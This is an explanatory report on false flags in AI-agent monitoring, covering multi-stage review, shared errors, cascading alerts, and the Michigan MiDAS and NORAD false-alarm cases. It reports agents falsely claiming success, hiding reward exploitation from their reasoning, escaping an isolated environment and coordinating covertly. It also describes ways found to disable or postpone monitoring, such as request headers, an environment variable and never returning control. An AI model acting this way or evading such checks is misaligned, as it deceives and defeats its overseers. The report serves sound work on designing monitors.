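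The sample is small, and part of the difference may come from how the researchers checked the flags. They used computer algebra for mathematics and a panel of language models for general issues, and the panel may have been more lenient. Still, a gap this large is a good reason for developers to calculate precision separately for each category of flag.

The audit also shows that the share of flags that are false can be misleading without the counts. When GPT-5.5 reviewed the machine-learning papers with more detailed instructions, it raised 9 false flags instead of 12. But the share that were false rose from 9% to 13% because its total flags fell from 131 to 69. Most of that fall came from the general flags, which were reliable.

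### Trusting the agent's own account

An agent may write that it has refunded a customer when the company's database contains no refund. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success and studies it in two sets of agent runs. In the first, agents failed 1,730 of 9,876 customer-service runs and claimed success in 616 of those failures. The second contained 1,879 failed runs on everyday tasks in apps such as email and shopping. The agent reported an outcome in all of these runs, and in 76% it reported success.

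AI judges were poor at spotting false success. Advani tried five models with several sets of instructions on the customer-service runs. Given one false success and one real one, the best judge rated the false one more suspect 64% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Simple detectors learned from labelled examples which words and phrases tend to accompany false success, and scored about 83% on unfamiliar tasks. In the app runs, the detectors used sequences of actions instead and scored 95%, compared with 54% for the best judge.

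Advani also compared how many false successes people would find by reviewing only the flagged customer-service runs. When each system flagged 10% of runs, the detector found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. Across the flag rates tested, the detector found roughly four to eight times as many for the same amount of human review.

That comparison is not fully direct, because the published precision and recall figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's test runs but about 45% of the judge's. At that higher rate, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs could have found only about 22% of the false successes. If the judge's results are adjusted to the detector's mixture, it would find roughly 16% of the false successes, and about 11% of its flags would be correct. The detector would still find more than four times as many, with 50% of its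 flags correct.

The judges seem to have relied partly on the agents' confident language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated runs with confident closing messages 0.27 to 0.36 points closer to complete than runs where the agent admitted failure, whatever had happened in the run. But when Advani removed the closing message, the best judge improved only from 58% to 64%. The app runs had no closing messages, and the judges apparently took a long series of actions as a sign of success, even if the agent had looked things up and changed nothing.

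The judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and unlike the detectors, they had no labelled examples to learn from. But the detectors depend on the vocabulary of one kind of work. One trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, scored about 69%. Checking the agent's claim against the database would be more reliable than either method, where a developer can do it.

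When Anthropic tested its monitors on three of its own incidents, it found the same weakness in its offline monitor, which combines Claude Opus 4.8, following written instructions, with a second-stage filter. In an incident involving Mythos 5, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, and Anthropic concluded that it would probably have missed the incident. The monitor relied on the model's repeated statements that its environment was simulated, and so treated the activity as permitted. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

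The transcript therefore already contained the evidence that the environment was real. Anthropic also showed the results of individual actions to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to see signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident.

The other monitors did better on the Mythos 5 incident, though auto mode mostly failed on the internal research model.

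| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New blocking monitors | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Cyber classifiers | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Auto mode | Caught (66% of actions blocked) | Caught (55% blocked) | Mostly missed (7% blocked) |
| Offline monitor | Probably missed (about 1% of actions flagged) | Caught (about 50% flagged during the attack) | Caught |

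Even when Anthropic scored the actions without the instructions, each cyber classifier flagged more than 40% of turns in every transcript, including many from before the model had reached the internet. Those earlier turns were part of the authorised exercise, so the classifiers would be impractical in cybersecurity evaluations.

The blocking monitors' perfect record is encouraging, but Anthropic had recently built them to detect this type of escape. The three incidents were also all known to be serious, so they cannot show how often any of these monitors would flag acceptable work.

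Hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor would not fully solve the problem. The offline monitor probably caught the internal research model's incident only because the model noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it. The monitor did not flag the actions or their results, perhaps because these did not make the harm clear. A developer could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and flag a transcript if either run does. On these figures, that would have caught all three incidents, but it would also produce the false positives of both runs.

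## How review stages filter flags, and when they share errors

If a developer runs two monitors side by side and accepts a flag from either one, the false positives of both add up. Running them in sequence leaves fewer false flags, because the second monitor reads only what the first one flagged, and a flag survives only if both agree. However, each extra stage can also reject a correct flag.

### Why the cheap stage comes first

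The invented monitor flagged 10,089 of 1,000,000 transcripts, 90 of them correctly and 9,999 wrongly. If the developer adds a slower, more careful second stage that passes 80% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones, 72 correct flags and about 500 false ones remain, so precision rises from 0.9% to about 13%. A person now reads about eight flagged transcripts to find a bad one, compared with 112 before, and reviewing every flag takes 48 hours instead of 840. Recall falls from 90% to 72%, because the second stage drops 18 bad transcripts in addition to the ten the first stage missed.

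Applying Bayes' rule one stage at a time gives the same answer. The second stage has a likelihood ratio of 80% ÷ 5%, or 16, which raises the odds that a flagged transcript is bad from 1:111 to about 1:7.

The order of the stages affects the cost. Say the first stage costs one unit per transcript and the second costs 100. Running the first on all one million transcripts and the second on only the 10,089 that the first flags would cost about 2 million units, split about evenly between the stages. Reversing the order would cost about 100 million units, or 50 times as much. The final flags would be the same if each stage judged a transcript the same way regardless of what came before.

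The first stage also needs high recall, because a later stage can remove a false flag but never receives a transcript that the first stage did not flag. The developer can accept quite a lot of false flags to achieve this. With a first-stage false positive rate of 10%, ten times the earlier rate, review would take about 11 million units in total, still far less than reading every transcript carefully.

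AI companies use the same arrangement to stop people misusing their models. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes two such systems, one from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind. Both start with probes and send suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic's system targets misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and checks both the user's message and the model's answer. Google DeepMind's targets misuse involving cyberattacks and checks only the user's message. In Google DeepMind's tests, existing jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) succeeded more than 1% of the time with every method. Neither system addresses the possibility that a model could learn to evade the probes during training.

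### OpenAI's four layers

In its post of 29 October 2026, OpenAI describes an internal monitoring system with layers numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response.

Layer 0 consists of the probes. OpenAI is still assessing whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, and Diario TI gives this as the reason for also passing on a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. For the invented developer, a 5% sample would contain about 49,500 transcripts, nearly five times as many as the first stage flagged. It would include, on average, only 0.5 of the ten bad transcripts that the first stage missed, so finding rare cases this way takes a lot of reviewing.

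Two important kinds of work skip the probes and go straight to Layer 1: frontier reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI trains its most advanced models by rewarding successful behaviour, and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which may mean that they would flag too much of this activity to save any effort.

Layer 1 is a model that looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. It reads recent activity with the same context the agent had when it acted. This helps it recognise when an agent had permission for something unusual, but if that context misled the agent, it may mislead Layer 1 too.

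For the work that skips the probes, OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes, in addition to the checks at the end of each turn. The timed checks would stop an agent from postponing monitoring indefinitely by never handing control back to the user. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, found this was possible when they tested an earlier version of the system in July and August 2026.

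Layer 2 is the investigating agent, which can find out what an evaluation was for and reconstruct the order of events. It could, for example, discover that an apparent attack was part of an authorised exercise. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for cases that may require someone to intervene, such as an escape from an isolated environment, while the alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

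The same flag can therefore be a false alarm for one team and useful to another. Google DeepMind used a prototype monitor to review about a million tasks by coding agents. The company says most of the flagged events reflected misunderstandings or excessive zeal, with no hostile intent. A security team looking for hostile agents would want a later stage to remove most of those flags, while researchers studying why agents exceed their instructions would want to keep them.

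Layer 3 is the comparison with network logs and telemetry. It covers internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning, and also draws on information from past incidents. The security investigator uses the result to decide whether to alert a person. For work that skips Layer 3, the Layer 2 security investigator can alert someone directly. Some critical alerts also pause the work automatically while the investigation continues.

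Human review covers less than the 15-minute alerts suggest. Diario TI reports that outside frontier training, alerts reach people only during working hours, so a flag raised on a Friday evening could wait until Monday. Alerts are switched off for internal Codex use. Diario TI also lists false alarms among the limits on OpenAI's alerts, so the earlier layers may still be passing too many false flags for OpenAI to page people about all of them.

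The design's main strength is that each layer adds evidence. The investigating agent has more of the history than the reviewer, and Layer 3 has records from outside the conversation. A second model given only the same material as the first could reach a different judgment, but it would have no new facts to help it correct a mistake.

### When one cause fools several stages

OpenAI describes its wider set of safeguards as defence in depth, meaning that if one layer fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. The layers give more protection if they fail for different reasons.

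The invented second stage passed 5% of false flags. Suppose that 10% of the false flags, about 1,000, come from agents installing security patches, which both stages misclassify as an intrusion. The second stage passes all of those and 5% of the other 8,999, so about 1,450 false flags survive instead of 500. Precision is then about 5%, and a person has to read about 21 transcripts to find a bad one.

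Adding another stage helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake as the earlier ones. The table shows what happens if the developer adds a third stage that also passes 80% of correct flags and, apart from the shared cause, 5% of false ones.

| Stages | Correct flags | False flags, no shared cause | Precision | False flags, shared cause | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
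| Two | 72 | 500 | 13% | 1,450 | 5% |
| Three | 58 | 25 | 70% | 1,022 | 5% |

The third stage would raise precision to 70% if there were no shared cause, but with one, precision barely changes and the developer loses another 14 bad transcripts. Giving the second stage a list of approved patches would be better. If that removed all 1,000 of the shared false flags, precision after two stages would be about 14%.

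A developer could easily miss this problem by testing the second stage on random acceptable transcripts. The patch installations make up only about one in 1,000 of these, so a test on 1,000 transcripts would include about one, and the second stage could look nearly perfect. But the patch installations make up one in ten of the first stage's false flags. The second stage's false positive rate is therefore informative only if the developer measures it on flags that the first stage raised.

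Stages can also miss the same behaviour. Layers 1 and 2 of OpenAI's system both read the agent's written reasoning, and *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's concern that this reasoning is becoming less useful. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than earlier models, meaning that monitors detect its mistakes and unsafe behaviour less reliably. If later models become less monitorable in the same way, the company expects to be much less confident that its current systems can detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour.

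Training could make this worse. If a model receives a lower reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to leave the misconduct out of its reasoning. OpenAI has seen agents keep exploiting their rewards without revealing it in what they wrote. It therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample, and keeps the sample in training. The model sometimes earns a reward for behaviour that OpenAI doesn't want, but punishing that behaviour might damage the evidence that several layers rely on.

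Probes and network logs don't depend on what the agent writes, but their place in the sequence limits how much they can help. Frontier training does not use the probes, and in NDTV Profit's account, the later layers investigate what the reviewing model has flagged. If that model flags nothing in the reasoning or tool use, the comparison with network logs may never happen.

Some faults affect every stage at once. METR and Redwood Research found that about 10% of the Codex activity OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July 2026. They also found two headers (settings sent with a request) that let the software making the request turn monitoring off. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the problems they found. If 10% of the invented developer's transcripts bypassed both stages, and bad transcripts were as likely to do so as others, recall would fall from 72% to about 65%.

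In March 2026, David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and found similar faults. He found that changing one environment variable, a setting on the computer where the agent runs, made monitoring much less likely. A bug also left calls to subagents, the helpers an agent delegates work to, unreviewed. Anthropic fixed the bug within 24 hours.

### What Anthropic's second stage removed

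Anthropic reported in April 2026 that the second stage of its two-stage pipeline removed 95% of the flags from the first, and that a researcher received about 30 summaries a week. If each summary covered one surviving flag, the first stage raised about 600 flags a week.

Anthropic also disclosed two mass deletions of jobs on a computing cluster, a shared group of linked machines. The first stage flagged both, but the second filtered them out. Deleting jobs can be ordinary maintenance, so a filter that removes false alarms about routine clean-up could plausibly make this mistake.

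The 95% figure doesn't show how well the second stage separated correct flags from false ones. A filter that discarded 95% of flags at random would reduce the reading by as much, but it would also discard 95% of the correct flags, so precision would not improve. The invented second stage removes about 94% of the flags it receives but keeps four-fifths of the correct ones.

To tell the two apart, someone has to read a sample of what the filter discarded. In the invented example, the second stage discards about 9,517 flags, of which 18, or one in 529, are correct. Reading 500 at random would take about 42 hours and find about one bad transcript on average. That is slow, but sampling the transcripts that the first stage didn't flag would be far slower, because only about one in 99,000 of them is bad. For mass deletions, where a miss does serious harm, a developer could instead send every first-stage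 flag to a person and use sampling only for less serious categories.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 uses data up to 15 July. According to Diario TI, the company still reviews transcripts of internal use after the fact, with monitors weaker than the models they watch. A separate monitor searches training data for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a loophole, and Anthropic says it doesn't train models against that monitor. The report says most high-risk internal use takes place where monitoring is active, but gives no percentages.

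METR reviewed the report in October and agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards. It found areas with reduced coverage, simple ways to disable monitoring, and human review that ran days behind. Diario TI, citing The Hacker News, reports that a Claude model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July and that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, ten weeks later.

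### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic monitors some of its activity only by sampling 0.2% of transcripts, or 1 in 500. This activity included the cybersecurity evaluations that led to its four incidents. If each incident had been in a single transcript, sampling would have missed all four about 99% of the time.

Once Anthropic knew about the problem, it could search its stored transcripts directly, but an earlier, narrower search still missed the fourth incident. More accurate monitors would not have helped, because no stage of a pipeline can review a transcript that the search leaves out. The developer has to widen the search to catch such incidents, even though this produces many more false flags.

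Anthropic's wider scan covered 481 million transcripts. Its first stage sent 9.2 million of them, about 1.9%, to the second, which identified all four known incidents again. A person spending five minutes on each of those 9.2 million transcripts would need about 767,000 hours, so the second stage had to be automated as well.

Finding all four again is encouraging, but four cases are too few to establish the pipeline's recall. If misses are independent, a pipeline that catches only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time. Anthropic also knew beforehand what these incidents looked like. Its conclusion that no others were as serious depends on the second stage detecting unfamiliar incidents among 9.2 million transcripts. In April, it had reported that a second stage dropped two mass deletions.

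An outside organisation investigating an incident may also need AI to read the evidence. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe how METR examined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a message board in about 1.2 million file fragments. METR used AI to analyse them, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to raise its usage limit, which went from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Hall and Thompson report that the investigators were still unsure whether the AI had described the other agents accurately.

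A human stage adds more when the reviewer reads the original transcript, because they can notice something that every monitor missed. If they read only a summary, as Anthropic's researcher may do with many of the 30 each week, they are much less likely to correct an error in it.

### Whether a model should monitor its own kind

Developers disagree about how much a model should review the work of other copies of itself. Supporters argue that the strongest available model usually has the best judgement. In the tests by Abbasi and colleagues, for example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 raised far fewer false alarms than a Llama model doing the same job. A weaker monitor may also fail to understand what a stronger agent is doing, or be easier to fool. Rein found that very basic manipulation deceived Anthropic's monitors.

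The argument against is that two copies of a model share the same training and may share the same blind spots. If an agent wrongly treats an action as harmless, a copy of it may well do the same. The table shows how much this matters if two monitors read all 1,000,000 of the invented developer's transcripts. Each monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| How the monitors err | When the developer accepts a flag | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
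|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | Both monitors flag it | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Independently | Either monitor flags it | 99 | 19,898 | 0.5% |
| Identically | Under either rule | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

If the monitors make identical mistakes, the second one costs money without improving the results. If their errors are independent, the developer can use the second monitor to remove nearly all the false flags or to catch nine of the ten bad transcripts that the first one missed. Two copies of a model probably fall between these extremes, because different instructions and evidence can lead them to different answers.

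Copies of a model might also cooperate. During the Hugging Face incident, agents running on one internal OpenAI model coordinated through a message board they had improvised inside a package manager, a tool for distributing software. The incident doesn't show that a monitor would protect a copy of itself, because those agents had similar tasks and a way to communicate, while a monitor has a different task and usually no such channel. But it makes it harder to assume that copies will act separately unless told to work together.

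Anthropic's Mythos 5 incident suggests that what a monitor reads can matter more than which model it is. The offline monitor was a different model from the agent, but it read the agent's reasoning and made the same mistake. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw only the results of individual actions often avoided the mistake. This is only one incident, and both models came from Anthropic, so they may also have shared some weaknesses.

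OpenAI responds to the concern about shared blind spots by saying that several monitors read each trajectory, including some that use older models. An older model is less likely to share a habit that a newer one picked up in its latest training. But it may also judge less accurately, and models from one company may have learned from much of the same data. Using several models may not help much if all the monitors read the same misleading explanation.

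A developer can check how independent its monitors are by comparing their errors on transcripts that people have reviewed. If the errors of the two invented monitors were independent, they would agree on about 100 false flags. If they agreed on 5,000 instead, fewer than 2% of their shared flags would be correct, even if requiring agreement removed no correct flags.

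## How later actions amplify a single flag

A false flag does more harm once other people or programs act on it or repeat it as if someone had confirmed it. A chain of such steps is called a cascade, and even a flag that was very likely wrong can start one.

### One flag counted several times

In the invented example, a flag raises the odds that a transcript is bad from 1:9,999 to 90:9,999, a probability of 0.9%. Suppose the same flag appears in three places: the original alert, a daily summary written by a language model, and a ticket that an engineer opened after reading the summary. A team investigating the agent finds all three and multiplies the odds by 90 for each one.

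| Reports counted as independent | Odds that the transcript is bad | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One | 90 to 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two | 8,100 to 9,999 | 45% |
| Three | 729,000 to 9,999 | 99% |

The team is now almost certain that the agent misbehaved, although it has learned nothing new since the first flag.

The correct rule is that a second report counts only for what it adds, given the first:

likelihood ratio of the second report = chance of the report if the transcript is bad and already flagged ÷ chance of the report if the transcript is acceptable and already flagged

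The daily summary repeats every flag, right or wrong, so its repetition multiplies the odds that a flag is correct by 1, and the probability stays at 0.9%. Agreement from the hypothetical second-stage monitor multiplied the odds by 16 and raised the probability to 13%. Many real reports probably fall between the two. For example, if a model that reads only the text of the alert agrees with 95% of correct flags and 50% of false ones, its agreement multiplies the odds by 1.9 and raises the probability to 1.7%.

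A reworded copy of a flag is easy to mistake for new evidence. Exact copies also occur, and OpenAI points customers who receive its alerts to instructions for handling duplicate deliveries. Each alert has an ID, so software can discard the repeats. If a summary or ticket leaves out the ID, a later reader may not realise that it came from the same flag as the alert.

### When a flag lowers the bar for the next check

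After a flag, it is reasonable to be more suspicious of a transcript and to need less evidence from the next check to reach a given level of confidence. But it is a mistake to make that check easier to fail and then interpret its result as if the check had not changed.

Suppose the invented second-stage monitor is told that another monitor has already flagged the transcript, and as a result it passes 95% of correct flags instead of 80%, and 40% of false ones instead of 5%. About 86 correct flags and 4,000 false ones get through, so precision is 2.1% instead of 13%. The second stage catches a few more bad transcripts, but its agreement multiplies the odds that a flag is correct by only 2.4. A team that still multiplied by 16 would be far too confident.

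A lower threshold can also give one agent a bad record. Suppose the developer lowers the threshold for any agent that has been flagged, and the false positive rate on its later tasks rises from 1% to 5%. Over the next 100 acceptable tasks, that agent would receive about five false flags, while an agent doing the same work at the ordinary threshold would receive about one. Someone comparing the two records might mistake the effect of the lower threshold for a pattern of misconduct.

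### When flags become training data

A developer may use an old monitor's flags to train a new one. If the invented developer labelled all 10,089 flagged transcripts as bad without checking them, 9,999 of the labels would be wrong. A new monitor that learned the labels perfectly would repeat the old one's mistakes and would score 100% if the developer tested it against the same labels.

When people check the flagged transcripts, they correct those labels but not the labels of bad transcripts the monitor missed. Suppose that in 90 of the invented developer's 100 bad transcripts, an agent deletes files without permission, and the monitor flags them all. In the other ten, an agent alters its logs, and the monitor misses every one. People check only the flagged transcripts, so the ten log changes enter the training data as acceptable behaviour. The next monitor learns from that data not to flag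 log changes, so new ones are labelled acceptable too.

The table shows what happens if log changes double with each new batch of a million transcripts.

| Batch | File deletions (all caught) | Log changes (all missed) | Recall according to the checked data | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | 90 | 20 | 100% | 82% |
| 3 | 90 | 40 | 100% | 69% |
| 4 | 90 | 80 | 100% | 53% |

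By the fourth batch the monitor misses nearly half of all bad behaviour, yet the developer's figures still look perfect. More training on the same kind of data can't help, because the checked data never include a log change. Checking a random sample of unflagged transcripts would break the loop, but slowly, because even in the fourth batch a 5% sample would contain only about four log changes.

### When action comes before checking

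An automatic action can make a false flag cause harm before anyone can correct it. It can also create what looks like confirmation of the flag, such as a suspended account or an unpaid penalty. Unusually detailed official records show how this happened in two older cases, neither involving monitors of AI agents.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, a computer system that looked for fraud by comparing unemployment claims with other records. Some flags arose because MiDAS spread a person's total income for a quarter evenly over its weeks, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, which heard a lawsuit over the system. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost their job would appear to have earned $500 every week. If they truthfully reported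 no income for a later week, the records would not match, and MiDAS would flag the claim.

The remaining steps could all happen without a person reviewing the case:

1. MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire and asked for a reply within ten days.
2. Certain answers led to a finding of fraud, and so did failing to reply.
3. MiDAS sent a notice of the finding, which gave the claimant 30 days to protest.
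4. If the agency received no protest, the finding became final, and the claimant owed repayment and penalties.
5. MiDAS sent monthly demands, set up payment plans and began intercepting tax refunds.

By treating silence as fraud, the agency greatly reduced the evidence it needed to find fraud. Sutton (2023), writing for the federal appeals court in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, recounts that the agency flagged the four remaining plaintiffs some time after they had stopped receiving benefits. People in that position have little reason to look out for messages from the agency. An honest claimant may have been about as likely as a dishonest one to leave the questionnaire unanswered, in which case silence was hardly evidence of fraud.

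Later stages treated the finding as settled. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the head of the unit that collected overpayments testified that her staff had no part in deciding whether a finding was correct, and that she could not stop a collection. When claimants phoned to question a finding, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service. If a claimant went bankrupt, another unit, which had no procedure for checking whether the fraud finding was valid, assembled a file for the attorney general's office, which could argue that the debt should survive the bankruptcy.

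Warnings from inside the agency did not stop the process at first. Stephen Geskey, an attorney who ran its policy group, testified that he had recommended against the decision trees MiDAS used to find fraud, but that nobody acted on his advice. Appeals were slow. FOX 17 (2016) reports that the backlog of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, though it had begun growing before MiDAS launched.

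The agency's director switched off automatic fraud decisions in about August 2015, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. The system had been running for 22 months. In September, the U.S. Department of Labor told the agency that an automated system could not make these decisions and that claimants must have a chance to respond first. The director disputed this reading of the rules, but a legal settlement later committed the agency to the changes it had made, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

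Early estimates of the error rate varied with the cases reviewed. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the findings in a partial review were wrong. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts as 20,965 out of 22,427. A few months later, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) put the error rate at 47.5% for the cases the agency had reviewed so far that year.

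*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) has the most complete figures, covering 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

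In total, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%, and was refunding more than $20.8 million. The computer may have sent investigators stronger cases, which could explain the lower reversal rate for investigated cases. Even so, the agency reversed more than 40% of the findings that an investigator had seen.

The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. So MiDAS often identified real overpayments but wrongly labeled them as fraud. If its flags had led only to a recalculation of benefits, they would have been correct much more often, and the claimants would not have faced fraud penalties.

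Appeals could not have revealed the scale of the problem, because claimants resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from this period that way. If the agency had looked only at appeals, it would have learned nothing about more than nine in ten of its findings. The training loop has the same gap, because nobody checks the unflagged transcripts.

The courts disagreed about how much protection the right to appeal had provided. The district court thought the notices came too late, because the agency had already ended people's rights to benefits and demanded repayment. Sutton answered that the four plaintiffs had 30 days to protest and lost money only months or years later. He ruled that the two officials still being sued were immune because no clearly established law had forbidden the procedure. He did not decide whether the procedure was constitutional. In a separate case, a judge approved a $20 million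 settlement for claimants. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* reports that the state acknowledged failing to have a person double-check the computer's conclusions.

### False missile warnings at NORAD

NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, had several false warnings in 1979 and 1980. These warnings triggered actions far faster than Michigan's flags did, but officers could compare them with evidence from another source within minutes.

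On 9 November 1979, test data simulating a Soviet attack got into the live warning computers. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes the false attack appearing on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bomber force. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command forces in a nuclear war, though without the president on board. The screens in all three places showed data from the same source, so their agreement was not additional evidence of an attack.

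NORAD officials recognised and corrected the error in three minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, but the warning had already started the response. After months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure. NORAD moved its software testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

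The next serious false alarm had a different cause. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains that NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screens stayed clear, and its staff could not see what the other posts were receiving.

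Hart and Goldwater and the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Carter, give the sequence.

| Time after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | The Strategic Air Command's screen shows two missiles, and soon afterwards 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | The Strategic Air Command orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
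| 6 minutes | Its screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and the duty officer calls a conference of the command posts |
| Shortly afterwards | The duty officer upgrades this to a threat assessment conference, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 minutes | The conference ends |
| 33 minutes | The Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

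The crews started their engines before anyone had confirmed the warning. The Strategic Air Command did this even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because a missile from a submarine could arrive in much less than half an hour and destroy any bombers still on the ground. If the warning was false, the crews could simply shut the engines down.

The Pacific Command's take-off is harder to justify. The command posts already believed the data were wrong when the duty officer upgraded the conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the upgrade set off another action, because the Pacific Command prepared its airborne command post for take-off whenever such a conference began. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

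Officers recognised the error quickly because satellites and some radars sent data directly to the command posts, and those displays showed no missiles. The warning system was built to compare satellite detections of a missile's engine heat with radar tracks of the missile itself. A faulty chip that corrupted NORAD's outgoing messages could not create either signal. It also helped that the false numbers were random, because the same number on every screen would have looked like confirmation.

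Three days later, the fault returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. A software change meant to catch the error did not do so immediately, and bomber crews started their engines again. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, says the response did not escalate to a threat assessment conference, although GAO later listed the incident as one.

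Most warnings never got as far as those on 3 June. From January 1979 to June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about matters such as unusual heat readings or sensor adjustments, and 147 conferences about possible threats to North America. They held only four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, and never called the final type, which includes the president.

One account suggests that a false warning nearly reached the president. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a night-time call reporting 2,200 incoming missiles. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning Carter when he learned in another call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

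Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June incidents had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, and that starting the bombers' engines was prudent. GAO was more worried. It said in its 1981 report that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis", and later testified that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor whose work the Archive summarises, argues that the outcome might have been worse if a false alert had coincided with a political crisis or Soviet missile tests. On 15 March 1980, for example, Soviet submarines launched four missiles in a training exercise, and one briefly appeared to be heading for the United States. If the chip had failed that day, the satellites and radars would have been tracking real missiles, and officers would have found it harder to dismiss the false ones.

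The alerts could also have spread to the Soviet Union. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the November false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond with their own, a US defence official could not rule it out. Each side might then have taken the other's precautions as evidence of an attack.

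Afterwards, NORAD changed the format of its test messages and added a screen showing what it was sending to the other command posts. The Strategic Air Command also changed its instructions so that, under most conditions, its duty officer had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. This added a quick check before the automatic action, using evidence that a fault at NORAD could not corrupt.

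### What a flag sets off in OpenAI's service

None of the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic described above is a documented cascade, in which one AI monitor's false flag leads others to raise more. The effects of a single flag are better documented. When a flag stops a customer's conversation with an agent, OpenAI offers no general way to resume it and warns that the stop does not undo what the agent has already done.

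A false flag can leave a job half finished. For example, an agent might be moving customer records to a new database and deleting each one from the old database as it goes. If the monitor stops it halfway, the records are split between the two. Leaving them split may be worse than letting the agent finish, but restarting the job could repeat some actions or fail on records that have already moved.

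OpenAI tells developers to stop sending actions from the affected conversation and to keep the relevant records. The user or operator responsible for the task should then review any changes the agent made. OpenAI also says software should not automatically retry the blocked work. Besides the risk to the task, a retry may produce the same false flag again. If the invented developer's software retried every falsely flagged task once and got the same result each time, its 9,999 false flags would become 19,998 without providing any new information.

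A stopped request carries the error code "misalignment_policy_violation", although the same documentation says that a flag does not establish a violation. If a customer's software saves the code without that explanation, someone may later read it as a confirmed violation or use it to train another monitor.

A customer could also conclude too early that the problem is over. A value of "true" in an alert's "request_paused" field means that OpenAI registered a block, but it does not confirm that the agent stopped. The alert may also give no reason for the flag. OpenAI says its alerts are not a complete history, so customers have to check their own task and tool records to find out whether the agent stopped and what it had already changed.

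## How false alarms change the people who review them

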